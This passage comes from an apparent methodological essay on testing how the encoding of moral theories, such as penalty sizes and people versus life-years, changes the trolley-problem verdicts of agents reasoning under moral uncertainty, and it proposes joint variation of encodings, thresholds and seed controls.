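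Yet a large enough change in the scores can outweigh such differences. A user can raise the scale of an arts charity until it is the first choice of every worldview except negative utilitarianism, which values only the relief of suffering. Rethink Priorities says that its staff spent many hours debating the numbers and often found that a worldview "could be plausibly represented in many ways". It adds that deontologists may not fit the format, because they may care more about what is permissible than about how much value an option has.

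These examples change one thing at a time. Rethink Priorities' *Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* goes further in isolating a cause by assuming that all its hypothetical health projects have roughly the same scale, so that differences in the recommendations reflect differences in values. This is a good control, but it leaves open whether the recommendations would hold if the projects differed realistically in scale.

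### Designing a better test

Before anyone sees the verdicts, the designer should list the admissible encodings and justify each one from the theory itself. If a deontologist holds that pushing is worse than switching, an encoding that reverses the two is inadmissible. A penalty deserves no preference just because a programmer picked it to stabilize training. If two versions are rival theories, such as one that counts deaths and one that counts years of life, the designer should say so, and can then give each a credence or, as below, report their results separately.

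The designer should vary the open choices together, because changes that are harmless one at a time can matter in combination. In the double trolley problem, cutting the penalty for pushing from 4 to 2.5 leaves flipping the switch in first place under both expected choice-worthiness and variance voting. Applying deontology's penalty for switching to each victim separately, which raises it from 1 to 2, also leaves switching first under both rules. Making both changes leads the agent to push the man under either rule.

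For a small joint test, suppose that these choices are open:

- the penalty for pushing is 2.5, 4 or 10;
- the penalty for switching is 1 for the act or 1 for each of the two victims;
- deontology charges nothing for each person the agent lets the trolley hit, or half a point;
- utilitarianism counts people or life-years, with the same ages as before.

They combine into 24 encodings, all of which make pushing worse than switching on deontology. The verdicts divide as follows:

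| Utilitarianism counts | Rule | Switch | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Expected choice-worthiness | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| People | Variance voting | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Life-years | Expected choice-worthiness | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Life-years | Variance voting | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The published verdict survives in 10 of the 24 encodings under one rule and 11 under the other. Nearly all of this fragility comes from whether the utilitarian theory counts people or life-years. The switch never wins when the theory counts life-years, but it is a fairly safe verdict when the theory counts people, where the remaining disputes about deontology's penalties rarely affect it. A designer with limited time should therefore settle what the utilitarian theory values before refining the penalty for pushing.

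The share of encodings that support a verdict, such as 11 out of 12, depends on how the designer spaces the encodings, as an even spread of credence does, and it is not the probability that the verdict is right. If the designer spaces them evenly over penalties of 1 to 4 for pushing, with the other scores as published, the switch wins in 59% of them under expected choice-worthiness and 86% under variance voting. If the designer spaces them evenly over the matching gamble probabilities, those figures fall to 27% and 60%.

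Thresholds avoid this problem. The switch wins when the penalty for pushing exceeds about 2.2 under expected choice-worthiness or 1.43 under variance voting, no matter how anyone spaces the encodings. A reader who disagrees with the designer about the right penalty can compare their own with these thresholds to find the verdict.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) reports a threshold of this kind. Its agent pursues a goal on a simulated bridge but also has duties not to push people and to rescue anyone who falls into the water. The moral rewards need a weight of 3.56 relative to that goal for the best policy to remain ethical in every state. Covering every state raised the required weight, so a threshold is informative only if the designer also states which situations it covers.

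When the verdicts come from trained agents, the designer also has to separate the effect of the encoding from chance differences between training runs. Singh and colleagues repeated their survival-game training runs with different random seeds and scored every agent in the same environment, regardless of how they had trained it. A test of moral encodings could also include, as a further control, re-encodings that should make no difference. For example, under variance voting, multiplying deontology's penalties by ten cannot change the correct verdict. If agents trained on the two versions still behave differently, the size of that difference shows how much noise the training produces, and only larger differences between other encodings are worth investigating.

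Such a study would take little computing time. Each of Ecoffet and Lehman's training runs took less than 24 hours on a single processor, so training variance-voting agents five times on each of the 24 encodings would take less than 120 processor-days. Ecoffet and Lehman's code is also public.
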